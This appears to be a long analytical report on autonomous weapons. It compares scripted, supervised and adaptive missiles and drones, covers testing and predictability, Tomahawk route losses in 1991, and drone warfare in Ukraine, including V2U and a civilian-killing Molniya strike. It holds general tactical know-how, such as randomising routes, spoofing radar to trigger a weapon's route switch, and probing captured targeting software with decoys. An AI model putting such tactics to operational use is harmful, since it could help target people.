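Hall argues that autonomous systems can be deceived in ways that humans cannot, because they lack common sense and a general frame of reference against which to check faulty data. Software that has learned only what rocket launchers look like would miss clues that might make a person suspicious, such as a launcher standing in the open with no tracks leading to it. Image-recognition software has improved greatly since Hall wrote this in 2017, so the human advantage may now be smaller. It would have to be measured for each weapon against the decoys its enemy actually uses.

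Braszko observes that the clearer video from fibre-optic drones helps operators identify inflatable decoys, so units can save their ammunition for real vehicles. This observation comes from an Army review of lessons from the war, not a controlled trial, but it suggests that picture quality matters. Decoys have long fooled human observers, and an operator watching a picture full of interference may do no better than the software. Jamming can therefore weaken the operator's judgment before it cuts the link.

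Decoys could reverse the result of the invented example. Suppose the enemy sets out enough of them to cut the autonomous weapons' correct choices from 80% to 40%, while the operators, with good video, still get 95% right. The autonomous weapons would then make 36 right strikes and 54 wrong ones, compared with 38 right strikes made with operators. Many of the 54 wrong strikes would hit decoys and hurt nobody, but the force would still have used up the munitions.

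Operators can also respond to changes nobody foresaw at launch. A pilot who sees a new anti-aircraft gun beside the road can go around it or turn back, and one who finds that the launcher has already left can save the drone for another mission. Software can do some of this if its designers anticipated the situation. On a ship, an operator who realises that an approaching track is a friendly helicopter and holds fire protects the helicopter's crew and saves ammunition the ship may need a minute later.

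All of this depends on the operator having a usable picture of the situation, enough time to act and some way to change what the weapon does. A pilot with a fibre-optic link and a parked target may have all three. An officer facing a missile travelling at 900 m/s has no time to intervene, however good the picture, and would protect the ship better by setting sensible firing rules before it enters dangerous waters.

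## Why are scripted missions predictable, and what does that cost in survivability?

The firing rules that a ship's crew sets in advance are a small script. A scripted mission sets the whole flight in advance, so the planner can easily predict what the weapon will do, and sometimes the enemy can too.

The US National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) divides unmanned systems into scripted, supervised and intelligent ones. A scripted system, such as a smart bomb or other guided weapon, follows a preplanned script using built-in physical models, and nobody interacts with it after release. A supervised system automates some or all of the planning, sensing and monitoring, while operators use a communications link to make decisions, interpret sensor data and diagnose problems. In an intelligent system, software takes over the operators' work, choosing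 among planned options, interpreting sensor data and coordinating with other craft.

This division is separate from the three levels of human control. A guided bomb is scripted, and a human is in the loop because a person chose its target. Another munition might fly a fixed search pattern and dive on the first launcher its software recognises. Its flight is also scripted, but the human is out of the loop.

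The Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy first used in combat in 1991, corrected its course in flight, but only to return to a route that people had chosen. GAO's *Cruise Missiles*, a 1995 report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the version of that time did this. As the missile crossed land, a radar altimeter periodically measured the height of the ground, and a computer compared the readings with a stored profile and steered the missile back onto the route. Near the target, an optical sensor scanned the ground, and the computer matched the view with stored black-and-white scenes.

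A missile that follows its script exactly will hit the intended target only if the script is right. In June 1993, the US Navy fired 23 Tomahawks at the headquarters of Iraq's intelligence service. Because of an error in the mission-planning software, three of them struck the points in their programs but missed the points that the Navy meant to hit. An engineer could have predicted every impact from the data on board, but the planners did not know that some of the data was wrong.

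### Where scripted behaviour ends

Penney, Olsen and Deptula (2022), in *Beyond Pixie Dust*, proposed a finer scale for drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. They wrote it for the Mitchell Institute, an air-power research institute within the Air Force Association, and wanted the US Air Force to field such drones sooner. Their framework divides a combat pilot's work into three groups of functions, each with its own level from 1 to 5. Core functions are controlling the aircraft and navigating, mission functions include managing sensors and releasing weapons, and teaming functions cover formation flying and sharing information.

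| Level | Name | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low automation | A person does most of the work, such as planning a route and entering it |
| 2 | Partial automation | The machine handles some tasks, such as exchanging data with the lead aircraft |
| 3 | Full automation | The machine carries out a prescribed sequence while a person supervises |
| 4 | Semi-autonomous | A person may set the tasks, but the machine settles their order and manner |
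| 5 | Autonomous | The machine also works out what to do when something unforeseen happens |

"Semi-autonomous" here has nothing to do with the Pentagon's use of the word for weapons that attack only targets an operator selected.

Level 3 is the highest level that uses scripts. A level 3 system is deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. It is also brittle, because it works only within a narrow set of conditions and outside them either stops or does something its designers did not intend. From level 4 upwards, a system may respond differently to the same input at different times and may skip a task altogether. Penney and colleagues call such behaviour "logical but not always predictable".

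Their example of brittleness is an air-to-air intercept. A drone approaches an enemy aircraft slightly to one side, to leave room to turn in behind it. The enemy pilot turns towards the drone, and the geometry no longer fits the programmed manoeuvre. The level 3 drone flies straight on, and the enemy gets a chance to attack. A level 4 drone would start its turn early, use height to tighten the turn or switch to another tactic. The example comes from a diagram of how such aircraft should behave, not from a trial, but the same problem arises with any script whose designers did not anticipate the enemy's move.

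Penney gave Air & Space Forces Magazine the comparison of an automated washing machine, which can run through a series of tasks but cannot sense an unbalanced load, stop and rebalance itself. Many washing machines now do this with ordinary programmed rules, so the comparison weakens the framework's usual link between adaptation and machine learning. A missile programmed to descend behind the nearest ridge if a radar locks on can adapt to that threat, but it is still scripted because somebody anticipated the radar. It will have no response to a threat that nobody anticipated.

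Grading each function separately allows a drone more autonomy in flight than in the use of weapons. Penney and colleagues apply the scale to a "missile truck", a drone that carries extra missiles for a crewed fighter. They would give its flying and navigation anything from level 3 to level 5, while the pilot of the lead aircraft still selects the weapon, the moment and the target. Such a drone could improvise a route around a new missile battery and still have a human in the loop.

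The National Research Council had also warned against measuring autonomy with a single number. A thermostat is completely autonomous but does something trivial, while a crewed fighter flies very complex missions with little automation. The council thought more autonomy could help a craft survive, mainly because every step that requires an operator slows its response to a threat. But the extra sensors and processors could reduce the craft's performance and make it easier to see and detect by radar. Electronics have shrunk a lot since 2005, so these drawbacks are probably smaller now. The council remarked that "a cruise missile is smart enough to do its job" and advised including no more autonomy than the task needs.

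### Counting the cases

Scripts appeal to testers because they reduce the number of situations in which a weapon might behave differently. Suppose a weapon's behaviour depends on ten independent yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is dark, whether the target has moved, whether satellite navigation works, and whether there are decoys nearby. Each condition doubles the number of combinations, so ten conditions give 1,024 cases and twenty give more than a million.

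If a narrow mission settles seven of the ten yes-or-no conditions in advance, only eight combinations remain to be tested. The planner might, for example, allow attacks only in daylight, in dry weather and in an area with no friendly troops. At one field trial a day, testing eight combinations takes just over a week, while testing all 1,024 takes nearly three years. In practice, testers run simulations and sample the combinations instead of trying them all, and conditions that vary by degree, such as wind, make the true number larger. Even so, each restriction leaves much less to test, which is why restrictions matter so much to the people who have to approve the weapon.

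There are two ways to reduce the number of cases a mission must be tested for, and only one makes the mission safer. The planner can rule a condition out, for example by attacking a site in open desert where no civilians live, or the script can ignore the condition. A missile that cannot detect a bus flies the same path whether or not one has stopped beside the target. The tester has only one behaviour to check, but if a bus is there, the strike kills its passengers. A script that ignores the bus is therefore as predictable as one whose planner has made sure there is no bus, but much more dangerous.

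Legal review becomes easier for much the same reason. A lawyer who knows the building, the warhead and the hour can ask who is likely to be inside and what is next door. If the weapon will choose its own target over several hours, the lawyer has to judge a whole range of possible attacks, including some nobody has described. A scripted route also lets the commander of a neighbouring unit keep aircraft away from it.

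However, the review depends on the information available at launch. GAO noted in 1995 that planners had to program a cruise missile with its target's location beforehand, and that only crewed aircraft could attack tanks and other mobile targets at the time. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, an official American history quoted on PBS Frontline's *weapons* page, adds that the missiles needed a lengthy targeting process and that nobody could redirect them after launch. If a rocket launcher drove off while a Tomahawk was in the air, the missile would still hit the programmed coordinates.

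### A game of routes

Scripted missions reduce survivability through repetition as well as rigidity. A simple game with invented figures shows the two effects separately. A force sends weapons against a target, and the enemy has one air-defence battery, which can guard one route at a time. The force loses 60% of its weapons on a guarded route and 10% on an unguarded one.

If the force always uses the same route and the enemy has learned it, the battery is there every time and 40% of the weapons survive. If the force chooses between two routes at random, with equal probability, the battery is on the chosen route half the time, so survival is the average of 40% and 90%, or 65%. With four routes, a weapon meets the battery a quarter of the time, and survival rises to 77.5%. The last column of the table assumes that each route needs the eight tests of the narrow mission.

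| Routes, chosen evenly at random | Chance of meeting the battery | Survival | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, which the enemy knows | 100% | 40% | 8 |
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 16 |
| 4 | 25% | 77.5% | 32 |
| 10 | 10% | 85% | 80 |

Adding a second route raises survival by 25 percentage points. Going from four routes to ten adds only 7.5 points and requires 48 more tests, and survival cannot exceed 90% however many routes are added. A force with limited time for testing would probably stop at three or four routes.

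The fixed route is a poor choice only after the enemy has learned it. On the first day, the enemy has to guess among four plausible routes and will be wrong three times out of four, so even a force that always uses one route gets 77.5% of its weapons through. Choosing routes at random preserves this first-day advantage throughout the war.

The choice of route has to be properly random. If a planner uses one of two equally good routes 70% of the time, the enemy will guard that one, and survival drops from 65% to 55%. The right mixture is less obvious when one route is better. Suppose the second route passes other defences, so that the force loses 30% of its weapons there without the battery and still 60% with it. The planner should then use the better route only 37.5% of the time, because the enemy is more likely to guard it. This gives about 59% survival wherever the enemy puts the battery,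 while an even split would give 55% if the enemy always guarded the better route.

The result also depends on how many routes the enemy can guard. If the enemy has two batteries covering two of the four routes, survival falls back to 65%. If another battery costs the enemy less than another approved route costs the force, the force can't expect to stay ahead by adding routes.

Finally, the extra routes in the game may not be available in a real mission. A planner may have to reject one because it crosses a town and another because the weapon lacks the range. Mission limits that protect civilians can leave only one usable route, which returns survival to 40%. The force then accepts more losses to reduce the danger to people on the ground. It can make up for those losses by launching more weapons or by attacking the battery first.

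### Tomahawks over Iraq, 1991

The best-documented case of repeated routes comes from the Tomahawk's first war. American ships and submarines launched 288 Tomahawks at Iraq in January and February 1991, and 282 reached cruise flight. The missile could navigate only over ground it could match to its stored data, and much of the desert was flat and featureless. According to GAO, there were so few usable routes that the Navy sent several missiles along the same one. Iraqi gunners who saw one Tomahawk could expect others to follow it. GAO concluded that the shortage of routes, together with tactics that kept the missiles clear of friendly aircraft, "may have contributed to missile losses".

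Those losses were small. The naval analyst Norman Friedman, in a 1991 book that PBS Frontline quotes, put them at at least two and possibly as many as six. The U.S. Naval Institute says two were probably lost and mentions reports of six. Even six would be about 2% of the missiles that reached cruise flight. Mechanical and other launch failures were more common, keeping 15 of the 297 missiles the Navy tried to fire from reaching cruise flight.

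According to Friedman, most or all of the missiles that the Iraqis shot down were in a single, hurriedly arranged attack, in which they had to fly one profile for most of the way. This detail supports the explanation better than the total does, because a 2% loss rate over the whole war could include a much higher rate in the one attack where the missiles were easiest to anticipate. The first missile in a stream revealed the route of those behind it, so the defenders did not need weeks of observation.

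GAO also cites a study by the Center for Naval Analyses, which found that Tomahawks fired in the first two days succeeded much more often than later ones. This would fit with gunners learning the routes, but the reported shoot-downs are too few to explain more than part of a large gap. The Department of Defense's *TAB F*, an account of the bombing of an Iraqi chemical-weapons site, counts 260 successful launches in the war, 73% of them in the first three days, so at least 70 missiles flew later. If all six possible losses were among those 70, they would lower the later success rate by about nine percentage points. The records are also poor, because several weapons often struck the same point and analysts could not always tell which had done the damage.

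*TAB F* adds that the Navy launched no Tomahawks after 1 February, probably because they cost too much for the size of their warhead. The halt does not show that Iraqi gunners had defeated the missiles.

Two later raids offer a rough comparison. In January and June 1993 the United States attacked single sites near or in Baghdad with the same version of the missile, and GAO reports success rates between 20% and 35% higher than in 1991. Because each was a single raid, the defenders had no earlier attacks in that operation to learn from. But the Navy had also had two years to study its mistakes, and the raids don't show which of these explains the higher success rates.

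The Tomahawks fired in 1991 are only an analogy for autonomous weapons, because people had chosen every target. Their losses are evidence about repeated routes, but they provide little evidence about what happens when software selects what to attack.

The Navy responded by adding satellite navigation to the next version of the missile, which opened up routes over ground the old system could not navigate by. The Navy also cut mission-planning time by up to 90%. GAO expected that "the repetitive use of a few routes" would no longer warn defenders. Each missile still followed a script, but planners could write many more scripts. However, a missile that navigated by satellite alone was less accurate than the older version and would depend on a signal that an enemy might jam.

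### Predictable to the operator or to the enemy?

Choosing a missile's route at random can make it less predictable to the enemy without making it less predictable to the operator. A planner can draw one of four routes an hour before launch and load it into the missile. The planner knows the exact route, and a lawyer or a neighbouring commander can examine it. The enemy knows at most the four possible routes, and has a one in four chance of guessing the right one. Even a captured planning manual would not help much, because it would give the odds but not the result of the draw.

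A scripted weapon becomes predictable to the enemy when a force reuses a script or lets the enemy find out which one is in use. The easiest way to prevent this is to make changes that require no new behaviour from the weapon, such as varying launch times, the intervals between missiles and the order of targets. These changes make a defender's work harder and give testers little extra to check. For routes and timing, a force can therefore avoid most of the trade-off by doing more planning and testing, without giving up control.

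Random choice helps less against changes after launch. If the enemy moves the battery onto the route during the flight, a weapon that cannot leave its route will fly straight into it. To avoid this, the force could give the weapon a sensor and let it switch between approved routes.

In the two-route game, suppose the sensor detects the battery half the time, and the weapon then switches to the other route, at most once. Of 100 weapons, 50 start on the unguarded route, and 45 of them survive. The other 50 start on the guarded route. Half of these detect the battery and switch, and on average 22.5 of those 25 survive. The remaining 25 fly on, and 10 survive. The total is 77.5, the same as with four routes and no sensor. The planner no longer knows which of the two routes a weapon will finally take, but people have tested and approved both.

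The enemy can exploit this rule too. If a transmitter on the unguarded route imitates the battery's radar, all 50 weapons there will change to the guarded route and only 20 of them will survive. The total falls to 52.5, below the 65 that would survive without any sensor. A reaction is also a small script, and the enemy can learn it through repetition just as it can learn a route. It can also learn what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator. Penney and colleagues describe remotely piloted aircraft that fly a triangular pattern until their fuel runs low and then return home.

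Another design gives the weapon more freedom but still allows some testing. The National Research Council describes software that assembles a path during flight from a library of agile manoeuvres that engineers have worked out beforehand. The enemy cannot easily foresee the sequence. Engineers can test each manoeuvre and each join between two manoeuvres, but they can't test every sequence, because a library of 20 manoeuvres gives 3.2 million different sequences of five.

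In *Bounded Autonomy*, the human-factors researcher Schraagen (2024) extends the idea of freedom within approved limits to all weapons, arguing that none is autonomous without qualification. People decide what a weapon should do and under which constraints, and the weapon acts within them. On this view, people control both a guided missile and a munition that searches for targets, and the two differ only in how wide their constraints are.

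The argument works well when the weapon chooses among routes but badly when it chooses among targets. A planner who approves four routes to one bridge can say before launch what the weapon will hit, but one who approves "any rocket launcher in this valley" cannot, even though that approval also limits the location and type of target. If the limits are wide enough, a weapon can stay within them and still do something its planner would have forbidden. Schraagen acknowledges that attacking a general class of targets brings a greater risk of false identifications and of harm in populated areas.

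The limits of a scripted mission matter most when a target moves. If a launcher has driven two kilometres down the road, a missile that follows its script will strike the old position and achieve nothing. An operator can redirect the missile, but that again requires a link. The Naval Institute says newer Tomahawks can loiter near an emerging target and receive new instructions by satellite. The missile can also search for the launcher by itself, but then its planner can no longer say which vehicle it will strike. Varying the route hides the missile from the enemy while the planner still knows the target. Searching for a new target makes the planner less certain of what the missile will hit, and mission limits can reduce that uncertainty but not remove it.

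### Behaviour that adapts or learns

A script is easy to check partly because people can read it. Software that learns from examples has no human-written rules to review. Its behaviour comes from its training data and many small numerical adjustments, so testers mostly have to find out what it does by trying it. Penney and colleagues describe machine learning as more adaptive, innovative and surprising than automation, and warn that it may be less reliable at behaving as people expect.

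Learned behaviour is attractive in air combat because opponents try to create situations that no script covers. Penney and colleagues report that a learning program beat a human pilot in all five dogfights of a simulated trial of basic manoeuvres run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The result is evidence that learned behaviour can outfly a person, but it does not show that the program's owners could have predicted each move.

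Adaptive weapons enlarge the testing problem in three ways. First, their response may depend on the order of events, whereas a script that ignores its surroundings behaves the same whatever happens on the way. If each of the ten yes-or-no conditions can change once during the flight, there are 1,024 possible situations before the change and 1,024 after it, or more than a million pairs.

Testing takes many more runs if a program's behavior varies randomly. One simulated run of a deterministic program shows what it will do whenever it gets the same inputs. If the program may act differently each time, testers need about 300 runs of each case without a failure to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a hundred runs. That makes 2,400 runs for the eight cases of the narrow mission and more than 300,000 for all 1,024 cases. Computers can do that many, but the results are useful only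 if the simulation resembles the real world, and an enemy will try to create conditions that differ from the simulation.

Interactions can also make a system hard to predict, even if it does not learn. Penney and colleagues compare this to an American football bouncing down a field, which obeys simple physical laws but is affected by so many small influences that nobody can predict its path. The result of dozens of simple rules acting on hundreds of measurements can be just as hard to predict. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, a 2015 commentary, gives the example of the 2010 stock-market "flash crash", when an automated sale interacted with high-speed trading programs and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% in minutes. Opposing forces cannot test their weapons against each other before a war, so neither side can rule out a similar surprise.

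When the learning happens also matters. Schraagen argues that a weapon able to change its own rules would be practically unpredictable and that responsible commanders would refuse it. This is persuasive for a weapon that keeps learning in the field, because the version that attacks is no longer the version that passed the tests, but less so for software that learns in a laboratory and that engineers then freeze. Frozen software may still surprise people in an unfamiliar situation, but its test results remain valid until somebody retrains it. Engineers must then repeat at least some of the tests, and an army that updates its software every week to keep up with enemy decoys may not have time.

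If the enemy captures a working copy of a weapon's frozen software, they can test disguises against it until one fools it. The weapon's owners can run the same tests, but they have to find and fix every serious weakness, while the enemy needs only one. The weapon might then be more predictable to the enemy than to its operator, at least in the situation that the enemy has prepared. To avoid this, a force has to vary its software as well as its routes.

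It is also hard to tell from outside how a system is working. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) notes that designers can specify a level of autonomy during development, but observers cannot measure it in the field, where a system may show more or less autonomy than specified. An operator who sees a drone flying straight ahead may not know whether it is following its plan or has run out of responses, as the level 3 aircraft did in the failed intercept.

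Pilots may reasonably prefer a script for these reasons. Penney and colleagues expect that some will want a more elaborate level 3 drone because they distrust non-deterministic behaviour, even though writing enough rules for it could take longer than training a level 4 system. These pilots would be worse off whenever the enemy does something the rules don't cover, but they would have a drone whose failures they can understand and correct.

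A force can also put a simple scripted check around a complicated adaptive system. A separate program ends the mission if the weapon leaves an approved area or exceeds its time limit, regardless of what the adaptive software proposes. Testers can examine that program thoroughly because it depends on only a few conditions. Penney and colleagues report that in 2021 two different drones running the Air Force's Skyborg software stayed inside their assigned airspace in test flights. An enemy who interferes with the weapon's navigation could still defeat the check, since it relies on accurate position data. Even when the check works, it limits only where and for how long the weapon operates. Inside the area, the choice between a launcher and a timber lorry still depends on the adaptive software, which is the hardest part to test.

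## What has combat in Ukraine shown about the trade-off?

Piloted, cable-guided and apparently autonomous drones are all used in the war in Ukraine, where both sides jam heavily and adapt quickly. The war offers more evidence on the trade-off than any other conflict, but much of it comes from soldiers reporting their own results and from companies that sell the equipment.

### Where a drone strike goes wrong

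Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to Bondar and Mande's July 2026 paper for CSIS. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026), an analysis in Small Wars Journal, cites a Ukrainian estimate that drones contribute to up to 80% of hits on Russian targets. These figures don't confirm each other, because the first is a share of missions and the second is a share of hits.

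A first-person-view (FPV) drone is usually a quadcopter that costs about €1,000. Its crew of three to six typically works 10 to 15 km behind the front line. A spotter drone finds the target, and then the pilot flies the FPV drone towards it.

The pilot's link to the drone often fails near the target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres. An FPV drone flying at an assumed 100 km/h would cross that distance in 7 to 11 seconds, so the pilot loses control just when steering matters most. Bigger jammers disrupt much larger areas. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with its drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then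 commander of the country's Unmanned Systems Forces.

Even without jamming, some attacks on moving vehicles would fail because the link is too slow. The study puts the signal delay at two to three seconds, and a lorry moving at 50 km/h travels 28 to 42 metres in that time.

### What software takes over from the pilot

Engineers on both sides have automated parts of the pilot's job separately, and the effect on human control depends on which part.

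| Function | What it takes over | What the pilot still does | Level of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation aid | Holding a course without a signal or satellite navigation | Finds and chooses the target | Unchanged |
| Target recognition | Spotting and labelling objects | Confirms one of them | In the loop, if the drone waits for confirmation |
| Terminal guidance | Steering the last stretch | Chooses the target beforehand | In the loop, though the pilot may be unable to cancel |
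| All three without confirmation | Everything after launch | Sets the area and the target types | Out of the loop |

VGI-9, a Ukrainian targeting system, includes a simple navigation aid, cruise control. When jamming begins, the pilot switches it on, and the drone keeps its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. More advanced navigation aids compare the view from the drone's camera with stored pictures of the ground.

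Recognition software used to work from about 300 metres. By early 2025 its range averaged 1 km in combat and reached 2 km in good conditions, according to CSIS. CSIS also says the software detects some decoys and camouflage that fool people, which weakens the assumption that people are always better at checking targets. But engineers have to keep retraining it as the enemy changes its disguises.

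Terminal guidance is cheap. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module with a camera and a small computer for $50 to $100. The pilot finds a lorry on the screen and flips a switch, and the software follows the lorry and flies the drone into it. Footage in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* shows the signal dropping several times, followed by a message that the drone is awaiting target confirmation. Once the drone has locked on, the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking". A Russian operator described the same procedure to state television in July 2026 (Aleshin, 2026, *Оператор БПЛА "Востока" рассказал, как ИИ помогает дронам атаковать цели*).

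CSIS describes a drone in this last stage as flying "without a human in the loop", but it is still semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's test because a person chose the target. At the assumed speed, the drone takes 36 seconds to reach the target if the pilot locks on from 1 km away. The pilot can adjust the attack for most of that time if the link lasts until the drone comes within range of a short-range jammer.

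A weapon can also lose its lock on a target. The guidance on Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, follows a moving object that stands out from its background, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. It doesn't classify the object. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet, a more expensive Russian munition, locked onto an armoured vehicle, presumably the right target and chosen by a person, but then swerved into a pile of debris.

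### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

In the most quoted comparison, from CSIS, software that flies the final approach raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The table lists this comparison with other figures for small attack drones.

| Figure | Source and date | Basis | Who had an interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15% of most low-cost FPV missions succeed; 30–50% with highly skilled pilots | CSIS, March 2025 | Interviews with frontline operators | Operators, who may want better equipment |
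| 10–20% without autonomous navigation, 70–80% with it | CSIS, March 2025 | Interviews with officials and manufacturers | Companies that sell the modules; forces seeking to buy them |
| 20–50% effectiveness for FPVs | *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions*, May 2026 | Fragmentary Ukrainian data | Units reporting their own results |
| 10–15 FPVs to disable one heavily modified armoured vehicle | The same analysis | Data that Ukrainian special operators showed its author | The same |

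CSIS summarises the gain in success rate as three to four times, but its ranges imply anything from 3.5 times (20% to 70%) to eight times (10% to 80%). It also reports that crews with the software need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Success rates of about 12% without the software and 75% with it would produce roughly those numbers, so the drone counts may be the same estimate in another form.

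"Success" may not mean the same thing in each case. CSIS notes that a guided drone has to land within a "reasonable radius", and that it may miss the weak point of a tank. A hit also doesn't always disable a vehicle. The Small Wars Journal analysis models an easy battlefield on which 72% of FPVs hit an armoured vehicle but only 50% disable it. Those percentages are the author's estimates, not counts of actual strikes, but they show how much the choice of measure can matter.

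None of these comparisons isolates autonomy from better drones, crews or tactics. Fitting a guidance module can mean replacing an analogue camera with a digital one, which itself gives the pilot a better picture. Commanders may give new equipment to their best units or save it for large targets that are easier to hit. If guided drones mostly went to highly skilled pilots, the fair baseline would be 30–50%, and the gain would shrink to 1.4–2.7 times. The opposite is also possible, because the software reduces the skill a pilot needs and might help beginners most. CSIS reports that people can learn to use such drones in half an hour to a day.

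Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it contracted for that year, so early results could easily be unrepresentative. Trench Art, a military news site, dates the technology's large-scale use to 2025 on Ukrainian FPVs and 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Yet the Small Wars Journal analysis still put typical FPV effectiveness at 20–50% in May 2026. Many FPVs may have lacked the software, or Russian defences may have improved, but the figure is a reason to doubt that guidance raises ordinary units' effectiveness to 70–80%.

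Figures for losses to jamming are even harder to find. CSIS lists jamming alongside pilot error, blocked signals and moving targets as causes of failure, but doesn't give a share for each. If its main comparison is right, terminal guidance saves 50 to 70 of every 100 missions, but that total covers all four causes. *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, The Gaze's summary of a Reuters report, includes a more direct account. A pilot with the call sign Mex struck what looked like a Russian tank about 20 km away and said there was "absolutely no way" to have reached it without the extra guidance. His account is good evidence that guidance can save an attack, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

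A proper test would use one model of drone, switch the guidance on or off at random, and use the same definition of success for the same crews on the same part of the front. Ukraine launches enough drones to do this in a few weeks, but half the crews would have to fight with equipment they believed to be worse.

Whatever its true size, the gain in hit rates came from drones whose targets a person had chosen. It supports letting a munition finish an approved attack after the link fails, but it is not evidence that removing the person from target selection would raise hit rates further.

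### Have jammers forced armies to remove the operator?

The spread of fibre-optic drones, which keep a pilot in control, is the clearest evidence that they have not. The 70% share covers only Ukraine's National Guard in September 2026. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) gave lower shares in April, 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian ones, but cited no source. The gap might reflect rapid growth, a difference between the National Guard and the rest of the army, or a bad estimate. By any of these figures, fibre-optic drones are a major part of the war.

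According to the Institute for the Study of War, both armies had trouble getting machine-learning drones to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and put their effort into producing more fibre-optic ones. They chose drones that kept a pilot because autonomous ones were not ready. Autonomous drones may now be catching up, but heavy jamming did not force the armies to give up human control.

The claim is stronger for longer distances. The Molniya-2 can fly up to 80 km, well beyond the reach of a cable. A person can still choose the target at that range if a radio or satellite link works until the drone has locked on. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, and CSIS reports that every mass-produced Molniya has basic terminal guidance of this kind. A drone with a cable or terminal guidance still needs its own pilot, so an army that wants to send hundreds at once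 with few pilots has a better argument for full autonomy than one that only wants to defeat jammers.

### The Bakhmut test

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described an attack that, if the account is accurate, had no human in the loop. Kokhanovskyy spoke to New Scientist at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The attack took place around the middle of 2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut.

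Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front in a mode they called "Terminator mode". People chose the area and time of the attack and instructed the drones to destroy everything they encountered there. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. The drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked without anyone approving the targets. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers, though *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) gives the number as at least two.

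All of this comes from one person, Kokhanovskyy. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), because Ukraine officially fields no fully autonomous weapons and prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the matter. According to the same article, he wants those rules changed and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, which for now would still need a human at the last step.

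Drones that have cut their link send back no video, and their onboard records are destroyed with them. Another observer, perhaps the crew of a spotter drone, would have had to see the bodies. The public account leaves out how anyone counted the dead, how many of the ten drones hit something, and what else was in the area.

The test therefore gives no hit rate to compare with that of piloted drones. It is also little evidence of how well the software could tell targets apart, because a drone ordered to attack everything hardly needs to. If Kokhanovskyy is right, the drones operated with humans out of the loop, and Ukraine tried the method once and didn't adopt it openly.

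### V2U

The best-documented candidate for a fully autonomous weapon in regular use is V2U, a Russian drone with a warhead of up to 3 kg. Ukrainian military intelligence said its key feature was that it could search for and select targets by itself (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Russia was then using it on the Sumy front, in north-eastern Ukraine.

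At that stage an operator could also fly V2U like an FPV, using the drone's mobile-phone connection and Ukrainian SIM card, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, published in June 2025. The radio specialist Serhii Flash counted 30 to 50 flights a day in three areas in mid-May. He guessed that the Russians were still training the software.

Later drones lacked that connection. According to CSIS, V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of external communication. These later drones had a computer that could run recognition software, which reportedly included a network trained to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and people. CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

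The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody could intervene, but it doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target. The Tomahawks of 1991 also flew without an operator, but people had selected their targets. The case for calling V2U autonomous depends on its recognition software. If Ukrainian specialists have described that software correctly, the late-2025 version was a human-out-of-the-loop weapon.

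The incident observers describe most often is weaker evidence. On 24 May 2025, Flash reported that seven V2Us had formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived towards cars and people in the market. CSIS interprets this as the drones leaving their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, and choosing targets together. But the attack came before the versions without modems appeared, so an operator could have directed at least one of the drones. The idea that the drones recognised each other by painted marks on their wings is also an inference from pictures, as CSIS acknowledges.

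Autonomy protects Russia's V2U drones from losing a control link to jamming, but Ukrainian forces have still brought some down with interceptor drones. No published hit rate allows a comparison with piloted Russian drones. Calibre Defence questioned how well the software would choose targets, since both armies drive civilian vehicles to and from the front. A howitzer has a distinctive shape, but software cannot easily tell whether a car is carrying soldiers or a family.

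### The Zaporizhzhia deaths

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

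The evidence comes from a New York Times investigation in August, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises. The drone flew in a group of about six, which transmitted no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Inside the drones, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts said it held pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

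According to this account, an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where the software would pick out a propane tank. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there without reaching a tank.

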